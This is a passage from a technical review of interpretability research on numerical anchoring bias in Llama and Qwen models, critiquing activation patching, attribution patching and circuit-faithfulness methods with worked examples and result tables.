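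Editing the vectors made GPT2-Small somewhat worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose from 31.2 to 33.5.

### A preferred letter and a number in the prompt

GPT-2's preference for A barely depends on the question's content, so a fixed vector that responds to the multiple-choice format could be enough to produce it. The effect of a numerical anchor depends on the anchor's value, and a fixed vector that favours one answer could not both lower estimates after a 15 and raise them after a 49. Li and Gao use the word "anchored", but their finding about late layers is therefore not evidence about where numerical anchoring forms.

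Owusu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, so a model could favour both the option nearest the anchor and the letter A. Their control prompt helps to separate the two biases. If a fixed preference adds 2 to the logit of A whether the slot machine shows 49 or a row of Xs, subtracting the control logits from the anchored ones removes it. Applying the same subtraction to the logit lens would show at which layer the anchor starts to push the model towards one answer over another, separately from any preference the model already had.

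## Activation patching and the case for early layers

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. It can test whether the model uses an anchor that a probe finds in a hidden state. Huang and colleagues used it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and concluded that anchoring is shallow, meaning it happens mainly in the early layers. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that processing at the anchor's own tokens matters only in the early layers.

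### Three runs of one prompt

The method comes from research on factual recall. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find out where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts such as the location of the Space Needle. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes a normal prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher saves every activation.
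2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which are the vectors that represent those tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, so "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, the researcher adds the same noise but resets one activation to its value from the clean run. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation was enough to bring back some of the lost information.

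Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state at the last token of the subject, around layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring hidden states in the final layers at the last position of the prompt also had a strong effect, which Meng and colleagues found unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

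Huang and colleagues applied the same procedure to ten SynAnchors questions, picked at random from those on which Llama had shown anchoring. Six included a comparison question and four included an irrelevant number. The clean prompt contains the anchor, so the clean answer is the biased one, and restoring an activation should bring the bias back.

In the comparison form, the researchers added noise to the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", the model's one-word reply, and the first and last tokens of the subject that both questions share. In the irrelevant-number form, they added noise to the number, the subject of the sentence containing it (such as the slot machine), and the subject of the question. They then restored the output of one attention or MLP block at a time, at one position in one layer.

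Effects of this size can be hard to detect. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single attention or MLP block usually did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a window of layers for the same reason. Huang and colleagues mention no such window, and patching without one gives a weaker signal that is easier to assign to a layer. A window can also make an effect look more concentrated than it is. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored windows of three, five and ten MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL, and the largest effects were 1.4 to 1.75 times as large as the sum of the same blocks' separate effects.

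### Scoring a restored activation

Meng and colleagues measured the probability of one correct answer. Huang and colleagues instead compared the model's whole set of next-token probabilities, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(P, Q) = sum over tokens *t* of P(*t*) × ln [ P(*t*) / Q(*t*) ]

The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical and grows as they differ. The score for an activation is the amount by which restoring it brings the probabilities back towards those of the clean run:

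score = D(clean, corrupted) − D(clean, restored)

Suppose the model can give only two answers, 27, which is correct, and 49, which is the anchor. In the clean run each has a probability of 50%. Noise weakens the anchor's pull, so in the corrupted run 27 has 80% and 49 has 20%. Restoring one activation changes this to 60% and 40%. Then:

- D(clean, corrupted) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223
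- D(clean, restored) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.020
- score = 0.223 − 0.020 = 0.203

An activation that had no effect would score 0, and one that restored the clean probabilities completely would score 0.223.

### The early-layer finding

On comparison questions, patching the attention blocks had a marked effect at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower", but not a clearly larger one than at the subject of the second question, which the model needs in order to identify what to estimate. Patching the MLP blocks had less effect at the anchor and the comparison words than at the subject. Patching either kind of block at the model's own reply had very little effect, which is weak evidence against the idea that much of the anchor's influence passes through the word "higher" or "lower" in that reply.

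The anchor and the comparison words had an effect only before the middle of the network. The pattern was similar for irrelevant numbers. Their tokens had some effect in both kinds of block, but less than the subject of the question did, and rarely in later layers.

Huang and colleagues infer that anchoring from comparison questions happens mainly early in processing, especially during detokenization, when a model combines separate tokens into words and phrases. They note that the anchor doesn't seem to cause a shift in meaning in the higher layers.

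The tracing covered only ten questions, all from the set on which the model had anchored. Running the same tracing on questions where the anchor had no effect would provide a useful comparison. If the anchor's tokens scored just as high there, the early-layer pattern would reflect how Llama processes any number in a prompt, whether or not the number biases the answer.

Earlier work gives some reason to expect that. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a strong effect in the earliest attention layers of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, at the last token of a subject's name. It attributes the effect to the model recognising the name and joining its pieces, much the same process as detokenization. Its prompts were simple statements of fact with no anchor.

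### Read early or formed early

The model computes its answer at the last position. Once attention has copied the anchor's information to later positions, the state at the anchor's own position can no longer affect the answer. The patching effect at the anchor's tokens can therefore fade even if the bias forms in much later layers, at other positions.

A toy network shows how this works. It has six layers and two positions, one for the anchor and one for the answer. Without an anchor, it would estimate 30.

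- In layer 1, an MLP block at the anchor's position converts the token into a quantity.
- In layer 3, an attention head copies that quantity to the last position.
- In layer 4, an MLP block at the last position retrieves the network's own estimate, 30.
- In layer 6, an MLP block at the last position moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the anchor.

The network answers 34 when the anchor is 50 and 26 when the anchor is 10. The table shows the effect of copying one activation from the run with 50 into the run with 10.

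| Activation copied from the run with 50 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Whole hidden state at the anchor's position, after layer 1 or 2 | 34 |
| Whole hidden state at the anchor's position, after layer 3 or later | 26 |
| MLP output at the anchor's position, layer 1 | 34 |
| Attention output at the last position, layer 3 | 34 |
| MLP output at the last position, layer 4 | 26 |
| MLP output at the last position, layer 6 | 34 |

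The estimate does not move until layer 6, but a researcher who looked only at the anchor's position would conclude that anchoring happens in the first two layers. The results at that position would be exactly the same if the adjustment took place in layer 5.

Restoring the whole hidden state at the anchor's position at least shows when the last position reads the number. Restoring a single block's output, as Huang and colleagues did, doesn't show this. If the head that copies the number were in layer 5 rather than layer 3, the MLP output in layer 1 would still be the only block output at the anchor's position with any effect, because the quantity would stay in the hidden state until the head read it. So when the blocks at an anchor's tokens stop mattering before the middle of Llama, this shows that later blocks add nothing important to those tokens, but attention heads at other positions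 could still be reading them in layer 25.

The attention results need the same care. An attention block's output at the anchor's position contains what its heads have brought there from earlier tokens. Information passed from the anchor to the rest of the prompt shows up in attention outputs at later positions, especially the last. Huang and colleagues did not report the last position separately, but only in averages over all the tokens without their own entry. If such an average covers 40 tokens, an effect at just one of them shrinks to a fortieth of its size. Their results therefore could not clearly show the late effect that Meng and colleagues found at the last position, even if anchoring produces one.

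### Arithmetic in a closely related model

A real model can show the same gap between reading a number and using it. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) studies how much communication between token positions Llama-3-8B needs to solve problems such as 42 + 20 − 15 without writing out any steps.

In the first 15 of the model's 32 layers, they replaced the hidden state at each position with an average over many problems that had the same token there. This removed any information about the other numbers in the problem. They then let the last position attend to the other tokens only in layers 15 and 16 (counting from 0), so the later layers had to finish the calculation from the information already at that position. On sums of three numbers, this restricted network still solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model had solved. The same restrictions gave the same figure in Llama-3.1-8B,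 the base version of the model that Huang and colleagues traced.

In the restricted network, the tokens of the three numbers have no influence on the answer after layer 16. But in both the restricted and full networks, the logit lens did not show the correct answer clearly until about layer 24. A causal trace at the number tokens alone would place the arithmetic in the first half of the model, although the calculation happens at the last position in the second half.

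This shows what is possible in such a model, but the model may process anchored prompts differently. When Mamidanna and colleagues put the numbers into a short story about cookies, the restricted network solved only 0.5% of the additions and 2% of the subtractions that the full model could solve. Prose evidently requires more communication between positions, and anchors usually appear in prose.

### A score without a direction

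The divergence score also doesn't show whether an activation moves the answer towards the anchor or away from it, and more positions would not solve this. In the example with 27 and 49, restoring the activation raised the probability of the anchor's answer from 20% to 40%. If the noise had instead pushed the model towards 49, giving it 80%, and restoring the activation had lowered this to 60%, the score would again be 0.203, even though the activation would be moving the answer away from the anchor.

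The logit difference, the correct answer's logit minus the anchor's, distinguishes the two cases. Restoring the activation changes it by −0.98 in the first case and by +0.98 in the second. Zhang and Nanda recommend it for this kind of work because it also cancels out components that raise both answers equally. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) add that the Kullback-Leibler divergence picks up a lot of variation that a researcher may not care about. However, a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit, which raises the logit difference and looks like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest checking the individual logits and comparing several measures.

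For Huang and colleagues' questions, the unwanted variation could be large. They added noise to the subject as well as the anchor, so the corrupted input may not show whether the question is about fjords or avocados. Restoring the subject would then have a large effect unrelated to anchoring. Restoring "higher" or "lower" might help the model detect that the answer should be a number. Restoring the anchor while the subject is still noisy shows how the number affects the answer when the subject of the question is obscured. The score compares the effects of the subject and the anchor on the answer as a whole, not on the bias, so the finding that the subject matters at least as much as the anchor is hard to interpret.

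*It's How You Ask* (2026), which studies how gender-associated wording in a prompt affects a model's answers, also uses this divergence to argue that the bias is located in early layers. It patched 1,034 pairs of prompts in a 28-layer model. The average divergence was between 6.4 and 6.6 in layers 0 to 7, but still 5.4 in layer 22. A decline of about a sixth is weak evidence that the bias is in the first eight layers, and the divergence doesn't show whether the answers changed in the biased direction.

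Owusu and colleagues used the logit difference instead, and their results place more of the effect in later layers in Qwen than in Llama.

### Random noise or a different number

Adding noise to the embedding of "49" produces a vector that the model has probably never encountered, rather than the embedding of another number. The rest of the network then has to process that vector. Zhang and Nanda tested whether this matters by comparing noise with swapped prompts, in which they replaced the key words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum".

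The two methods gave different results for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of restoring MLP blocks peaked clearly around layer 16. With swapped prompts, the peak was much lower and hardly stood out. Across the settings tested, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped prompts.

Zhang and Nanda found a possible reason in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Certain attention heads near the end of the network copy the right name to the last position. On normal sentences, these heads put an average of 58% of their attention on Mary. When the researchers swapped the names, the heads switched their attention to the other name, as they should. When the researchers instead added noise to the second "John", the heads put 26% of their attention on Mary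 and 21% on John.

Damage from noise was also harder to repair. Restoring a set of earlier heads that guide the name-copying heads recovered all of the logit difference after a swap, but only 49% of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this tentative evidence that noise disrupts the model's normal operation as well as removing information. They do not claim that noise always inflates results, and on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J the swapped prompts gave the sharper peak.

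The amount of noise also matters. Meng and colleagues set it at three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings and found that much smaller amounts had too little effect to trace. Huang and colleagues do not report how much noise they used.

Zhang and Nanda also found that the first three layers of GPT-2 scored highly whatever the task, because the first MLP block has a large influence on everything that follows. They therefore left those layers out of their interpretation. If Llama's first layers behave similarly, we can learn little about anchoring from high scores there.

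### Swapping a low anchor for a high one

A better test would use two ordinary prompts that differ only in the anchor. For example, the first could begin with "The slot machine stopped on 15" and the second with "The slot machine stopped on 49", followed by the same question. The researcher would run the model on the second prompt and save its activations, then run it on the first and copy in one saved activation at a time, for every position and layer. The researcher would measure how far each copied activation moves the answer from values near 15 towards values near 49.

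Both runs would include the full question, with no added noise. Patching an activation would have an effect only if that activation depended on the anchor's value, and the sign of the effect would show whether the answer moved towards the new anchor. Tracing every position would also show how the anchor influences the answer. If the effect moved straight from the number to the last position, the attention heads there would be taking information directly from the anchor. If it passed through the question's tokens first, the anchor would be changing how the model represents the question.

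Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used activation patching to study arithmetic in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They gave the model pairs of questions that differed only in their numbers and copied the output of each attention and MLP block, at every position, from one question's run to the other's. The blocks that had the largest effects on the answer were the first MLP block at the number tokens and, at the last position, attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 and MLP blocks around layer 20.

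Stolfo and colleagues then chose pairs of questions with different numbers but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. The effects at the number tokens and in the attention blocks remained, but the effect of the late MLP blocks fell sharply. They concluded that the attention blocks carry the numbers to the last position and that the late MLP blocks produce the result. If they had traced only the number tokens, as in the toy network, they would have found only the first step.

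With a comparison question, the swap would usually also change the model's reply from "higher" to "lower". A researcher could keep the reply the same in both runs or treat the reply as another position to trace.

Swapping a low anchor for a high one would miss components that respond to what the two have in common, such as the presence of a number. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of", which finds components that distinguish the two people but not those that lead the model to name a country in both cases. To find components that respond to any number regardless of its value, a researcher would need a third prompt with the number replaced by Xs.

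Patching in both directions would also help. Suppose two heads each carry the anchor to the last position and either one is enough to bias the answer. Copying one head's output from the anchored run into the control run produces the bias, so both heads look important. Copying one head's output from the control run into the anchored run changes nothing, because the other head still carries the number. If the bias needs both heads, the first patch changes nothing and the second removes the bias. Huang and colleagues patched in only one direction, which can show that an activation is sufficient to restore part of the answer but not that it is necessary.

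### Does the location predict a remedy?

If anchoring happened mainly in the early layers, correcting those layers' contribution to the answer might reduce it. Huang and colleagues tested *DoLa* (2023), a method that seems suited to this. It compares the model's final prediction with one taken from an earlier layer and favours tokens whose probability rises between the two. They used two settings, one that takes the earlier prediction from lower layers and one that takes it from higher layers.

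They also tested five other remedies on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

- The cautious prompt tells the model to interpret the question carefully.
- The background prompt adds a relevant fact, such as the number of households in the UK for a question about the country's plastic waste.
- Self-improvement shows the model its previous answer and asks for a more accurate one.
- Fine-tuning trains the model on unbiased conversations about some of the questions.
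- The reasoning prompt, which Huang and colleagues call Anti-DP, asks the model to set out its own criteria without relying on any reference value. The model reasons for up to 128 tokens and then answers again.

The table gives the percentage of questions that counted as anchored.

| Remedy | Llama, comparison | Llama, irrelevant number | Llama, all | Qwen, comparison | Qwen, irrelevant number | Qwen, all |
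|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| Cautious prompt | 38.3 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 46.7 | 37.5 | 43.0 |
| Background prompt | 43.3 | 62.2 | 50.5 | 38.3 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| Self-improvement | 36.7 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 55.0 | 37.5 | 48.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.3 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 27.5 | 37.0 |
| DoLa, lower layers | 36.7 | 38.9 | 37.5 | 43.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| DoLa, higher layers | 38.3 | 38.9 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
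| Reasoning prompt | 19.0 | 33.3 | 24.7 | 34.5 | 50.0 | 40.8 |

DoLa made little difference. The overall percentages correspond to two or three more anchored questions in Llama and either no change or two fewer in Qwen. It did somewhat better on the average Anchor Index for comparison questions, which fell from 0.394 to 0.369 or 0.377 in Llama and from 0.463 to 0.420 or 0.393 in Qwen.

This failure is not strong evidence against an early location, because DoLa contrasts the final prediction with an earlier layer's prediction at the last position and doesn't act on the anchor's tokens. If the anchor's influence reaches that position only in the middle of the network, predictions from earlier layers don't contain it, and the contrast can't remove it. A more direct test would stop later positions from attending to the anchor in a few layers at a time and measure how the estimate changes. This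 would be more useful for finding the mechanism than as a remedy, since a developer who already knows which token is the anchor could delete it from the prompt.

The reasoning prompt halved the share of anchored comparison questions in Llama and reduced it in Qwen. Self-improvement also gives the model an extra chance to answer but was much less effective on these questions, so the extra chance doesn't explain the reduction. With irrelevant numbers, however, the reasoning prompt increased the share of anchored questions, especially in Qwen, where it rose from 35.0% to 50.0%. This may be because telling the model to set aside a reference value draws attention to a number that would otherwise have had little effect on the answer.

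Huang and colleagues take the improvement as support for their view that reasoning can weaken a shallow bias. However, the reasoning adds new text to the prompt, and every layer processes that text. It could reduce the anchor's influence whether the bias forms in layer 5 or layer 25, so the improvement doesn't help locate the bias. The prompt also combines a warning about reference values with written reasoning, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

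The small gain from fine-tuning is probably an underestimate. Huang and colleagues kept the original results for the training questions and tested the tuned model only on the rest, so the overall percentages include questions whose results could not improve.

Knowing where anchoring forms might not tell a developer where to intervene. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. They used causal tracing to measure how strongly each layer was involved in recalling a fact, then edited the MLP weights in different layers to replace the fact with a false one. Layers with stronger tracing effects were not better places to edit. At layer 6, the standard choice for this editing method, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to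 zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Replacing a stored fact differs from weakening an anchor, but a developer editing weights to reduce anchoring would have similar reason to try several layers instead of relying on a trace to pick one.

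## Scoring the connections that carry the anchor

Huang and colleagues traced ten questions in one model, restoring one activation at a time. Testing every connection between components this way would take far longer. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections, or edges, in GPT-2 Small, which has only 12 layers. The same counting method gives about 936,000 edges in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 million in Llama-3.1-8B. An exact test needs a separate run for each edge and each pair of prompts. Owusu and colleagues instead estimated the effects from gradients, which takes only a few runs for all the edges together. They then checked the highest-scoring edges by patching them directly.

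### Nine options and a row of Xs

A gradient is computed from a single number, but an estimate written in digits may take several tokens. Owusu and colleagues therefore turned 100 questions from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset into multiple choice. Each question has nine options, including the correct value, the low and high anchors, and values in between. The model answers with a letter, so each option has exactly one logit.

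Each anchored prompt has its own control, in which a row of Xs takes up as many tokens as the number. The gradient methods below all require prompts that line up token by token, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes.

Models can favour a particular letter or position, as GPT-2 does with A, so the researchers also shuffled the options. They measured behaviour by averaging over 20 random orders. To study the network's internals, they used four rotations of each list, which gave 400 pairs of prompts per anchor.

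The number of options mattered a great deal. Owusu and colleagues tried menus of two to nine options and counted the questions on which the low anchor lowered the model's average answer and the high anchor raised it.

| Model | 2 options | 3 options | 5 options | 7 options | 9 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 27% | 55% | 80% | 90% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 2% | 12% | 40% | 58% | 66% |
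| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 87% | 86% | 76% | 83% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 38% | 40% | 42% | 52% | 58% |

If each anchor moved the answer up or down at random, about 25% of the questions would pass. With two options, barely more than that passed for the base Qwen, and far fewer passed for the tuned Qwen. The tuned model's average answer rose by 10.5% of the range after a low anchor and fell by 42.1% after a high one, so on average its answers moved away from the anchor.

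Owusu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. A menu of two that spans the anchors presumably contains only the anchors, so if the model avoids an option because it matches the slot machine's number, it can only choose the opposite anchor. A menu of nine also offers values close to the number. The researchers had good reason to use nine options, since menus of two or three did not reliably produce the effect they wanted to locate. But that choice ties their results to one format, because the same tuned Qwen anchors with nine options and does the opposite with two.

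### From logits to odds

To score the network's components, Owusu and colleagues used the logit difference, *m*, which here is the correct option's logit minus that of the option matching the anchor. They measured how far the anchor changes it:

Δ*m* = *m* in the anchored prompt − *m* in the control prompt

Suppose the option "27 days" has a logit of 5 in the control prompt and "49 days" has a logit of 2, so *m* is 3. When the slot machine stops on 49, the logits become 4.5 and 3, so *m* falls to 1.5 and Δ*m* is −1.5. The odds of the correct answer over the anchor's answer are exp(*m*), so the anchor multiplies them by exp(−1.5), or about 0.22.

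For each model, the table gives the average Δ*m*, the factor by which that average multiplies the odds, and a correlation with the expected-value shift. Because the factor comes from an average of logarithms, it describes a typical question rather than the average change in the odds.

| Model | Δ*m*, low anchor | Δ*m*, high anchor | Odds multiplied by, low | Odds multiplied by, high | Correlation, low | Correlation, high |
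|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −1.28 | −2.29 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | −3.69 | −7.10 | 0.025 | 0.0008 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −0.78 | −1.41 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

High anchors cut the odds about tenfold in the base Qwen and by about a quarter in the base Llama. In the tuned Qwen they cut the odds more than a thousandfold, but the model's expected value rose by only 20.2% of the range between the lowest and highest options, compared with 13.4% in the base Qwen. (On the slot-machine question, with options from 15 to 49 days, 13.4% is about four and a half days.) If the odds start at a million to one in favour of the correct answer, they are still about 800 to one after such a fall.

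The correlations measure whether the questions with the largest falls in *m* were also those where the estimate moved furthest towards the anchor. For high anchors, this was mostly true in the two base models, but the relationship was weak in the tuned Llama, with a correlation of 0.18. All four correlations for low anchors are below 0.5. Explaining the change in *m* therefore explains much of the shift in the estimate in some cases and rather little in others.

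One reason for the gap is that *m* ignores seven of the nine options. If the slot machine stops on 49 and the model's estimate moves from 27 towards 15, the logit of 27 falls. This lowers *m* and counts as anchoring, even though the estimate has moved away from the anchor. A general loss of confidence in the correct answer has the same effect.

The tuned Qwen shows signs of such movement. Low anchors shifted 37% of its probability between options but lowered its expected value on only 75 of the 100 questions. That is still more consistent than the 50% Owusu and Feldman found for the same model with a different control prompt.

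### A gradient in place of a patch

The idea of estimating patches from gradients comes from Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*. Suppose a researcher wants to know how *m* would change if one attention head's output in the control run were replaced by its output in the anchored run. The gradient of *m* gives the rate at which *m* changes as each number in that output changes. If the replacement is small enough for the rate to stay roughly constant, the effect is the size of the change multiplied by the rate:

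node score = (output in anchored run − output in control run) · (gradient of *m* with respect to that output)

The dot means multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. If a head's output has two numbers and goes from (1, 2) to (3, 1), the change is (2, −1). With a gradient of (−0.4, 0.1), the score is 2 × (−0.4) + (−1) × 0.1 = −0.9, so the patch should lower *m* by about 0.9. A component scores near zero if the anchor doesn't change its output, or if *m* doesn't depend on the change.

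This saves a lot of computation because one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every component at once. Scoring the whole network takes only that pass and one ordinary run on each prompt. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times as fast as patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method from components to the edges between them. Each component in a transformer adds its output to the hidden state, so the input of a later component is a sum of the outputs of all the earlier ones. Patching the edge from component *u* to component *v* changes only *u*'s term in the sum that *v* receives:

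edge score = (output of *u* in anchored run − output of *u* in control run) · (gradient of *m* with respect to the input of *v*)

Suppose a head in layer 10 picks up the number 49, and two later components read its output. One lowers *m* by 0.9 and the other raises it by 0.7. The edge scores record these effects separately, but the head's node score is their sum, −0.2, which makes the head look unimportant.

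Owusu and colleagues treat each head or MLP block as a single component across all positions in the prompt. A high score can therefore show that an edge matters to *m*, but not whether it matters at the anchor's tokens, in the question or at the last position. Huang and colleagues' tracing distinguished between tokens but did not measure which way the answer moved.

The estimates can be poor. In GPT-2 Small, Nanda found that they matched the effects of real patches well for attention head outputs but poorly for whole hidden states and the first MLP block, where a patch is too large a change for a constant rate to hold. In a small model that completes code documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimated effects of edges accounted for only 27% of the variance in the real effects.

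In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two ways an important component can get a score that is much too low. First, its direct effect on the output and its effect through later components may nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating either one wipes out what is left. Second, an attention head may already give almost all its attention to one token, so a slight change makes no difference, although a large one would redirect its attention. They recommend using the scores as a first filter and then actually patching the highest-ranked components.

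### Averaging gradients along a path

The trouble with a saturated attention head is easier to see in a function of one variable. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this one:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

For *x* between 0 and 1, *f* equals *x*, and above 1 it stays at 1. Going from *x* = 0 to *x* = 2 therefore raises *f* by exactly 1. The gradient at *x* = 2 is 0, so the estimate using that gradient is 2 × 0 = 0. The gradient at *x* = 0 is 1, which gives an estimate of 2 × 1 = 2. An estimate from a single gradient can therefore be zero or twice the true change, depending on where the researcher measures the gradient.

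Sundararajan and colleagues propose integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along the straight line between the two points. Here the gradient is 1 for half of the line and 0 for the other half, so the average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 gives the correct answer, 1. In practice, researchers sample a few points. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. This is slightly low but much closer than 0 or 2.

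Hanna and colleagues applied this to edges. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in five steps, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

edge score with integrated gradients = (change in output of *u*) · (average over the blends of the gradient of *m* with respect to the input of *v*)

On six simple language tasks in GPT-2 Small, these scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the effects of real patches, always higher than that of scores from a single gradient. On one task, matching verbs to their subjects, the single-gradient method recovered none of the model's behaviour with fewer than 1,000 edges. It had scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block too low, while the other methods ranked that edge highly.

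For anchoring, the blends lie between the embeddings of "49" and a row of Xs, and no real token has such an embedding. The objection to adding random noise therefore applies here too, but less strongly, because the blends affect only the ranking of the edges and the later test uses activations from real prompts.

The scores also aren't shares of the anchor's total effect. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the credits from integrated gradients add up to the total change in the output, but their proof covers a model's inputs, not the edges between its components. If a signal passes through three edges in a row, each can get full credit for it.

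### How much of the gap a circuit recovers

After ranking the edges, Owusu and colleagues kept the top-scoring ones as a circuit. They ran the control prompt but overwrote every edge outside the circuit with its activation from the anchored run. If the circuit is empty, the model behaves as if it had seen the anchor. If the circuit contains every edge, the model behaves as if it had not. Faithfulness measures where a given circuit falls between the two:

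faithfulness = (*m* with circuit − *m* anchored) / (*m* control − *m* anchored)

In the base Qwen, high anchors lower *m* by 2.29. As a hypothetical example, if *m* averaged 3.00 in the control prompts, it would average 0.71 in the anchored ones. A circuit that raised it to 2.30 would have a faithfulness of (2.30 − 0.71) / 2.29, or 0.69. A faithful circuit is a set of edges that can keep the answer close to its unanchored state while the anchor affects the rest of the network.

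The score depends on how researchers overwrite the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly minor changes to this method can alter faithfulness scores considerably. A score from this experiment is therefore not comparable with one from a study that, for example, sets the other edges to zero.

Faithfulness also depends on the size of the circuit, so Owusu and colleagues summarized it across sizes using a measure from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of examining the internals of language models. They measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network, and took the area under the resulting curve. The table gives this area for high anchors and then for low anchors.

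| Method | Qwen, base | Qwen, tuned | Llama, base | Llama, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes, single gradient | 0.490 / 0.361 | 0.455 / 0.375 | 0.671 / 0.636 | 0.459 / 0.659 |
| Nodes, integrated gradients | 0.657 / 0.705 | 0.627 / 0.650 | 0.626 / 0.714 | 0.602 / 0.657 |
| Edges, single gradient | 0.923 / 0.939 | 0.844 / 0.862 | 0.946 / 0.958 | 0.910 / 0.840 |
| Edges, integrated gradients | 0.965 / 0.971 | 0.966 / 0.962 | 0.971 / 0.936 | 0.953 / 0.915 |
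| Random edges | 0.265 / 0.257 | 0.253 / 0.250 | 0.251 / 0.328 | 0.251 / 0.250 |

Edges outperformed nodes in every column. For edges, integrated gradients improved on a single gradient in seven of the eight comparisons, all except low anchors in the base Llama. For nodes, they improved on it in six of the eight.

The scale of these scores is misleading at both ends. Random edges score about 0.25 without doing anything useful. A circuit with 100% of the edges is the whole network, so its faithfulness is always 1. Even if the circuit recovers nothing at 50% of the edges, the area under the line between those two points is still 0.25. Scores are therefore informative only above about 0.25, and the 0.361 for nodes in the base Qwen is close to the bottom of that range.

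A high area is weak evidence that a small circuit is enough, because four fifths of the area comes from circuits with more than 20% of the edges. A ranking that recovered nothing with 5% of the edges and everything with 10% or more would still score 0.925, about the same as single-gradient edges in the base Qwen.

The scores at 5% are more informative. The top 5% of edges ranked by integrated gradients recovered nearly all of the high anchors' effect in the base Qwen (0.998) and most of it in the two Llama models (0.856 and 0.864). For low anchors, they recovered 0.917 in the base Qwen and 0.678 in the base Llama, but only 0.408 in the tuned Llama, although the area for the same ranking is 0.915. Random sets of the same size recovered essentially nothing, so the highly ranked edges clearly matter. But 5% is about 47,000 edges in Qwen and 80,000 in Llama, far too many for anyone to work out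 what each one does.

One would expect edge methods to outperform node methods for almost any behaviour, so their advantage in the anchoring task is not enough to support Owusu and colleagues' conclusion that anchoring is better understood as pathways between components than as a property of a few biased components. Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges, so a circuit built from nodes fills its edge limit with many edges that contribute nothing. In their tests, edge methods beat the corresponding node methods on every task and model where they ran both, including arithmetic and school science questions.

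### Other circuits might do as well

Like Huang and colleagues' tracing, this test runs in only one direction, so a circuit that recovers the control answer may not be necessary for anchoring. If the bias needs two heads, a circuit that keeps either one free of the anchor has a faithfulness of 1 but leaves out the other head. Putting the anchored activations into the circuit alone would reveal the omission, because the answer would not move. The researchers could also test whether the edges outside the circuit recover the control answer on their own. If they did, the original circuit would not be necessary.

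Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that many different circuits may reach the same faithfulness, and there is evidence that this happens in practice. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. They used two methods, integrated gradients and one that passes credit back through the layers by a different rule. Of the components that at least one method selected for a given task, both methods selected only 23% on average.

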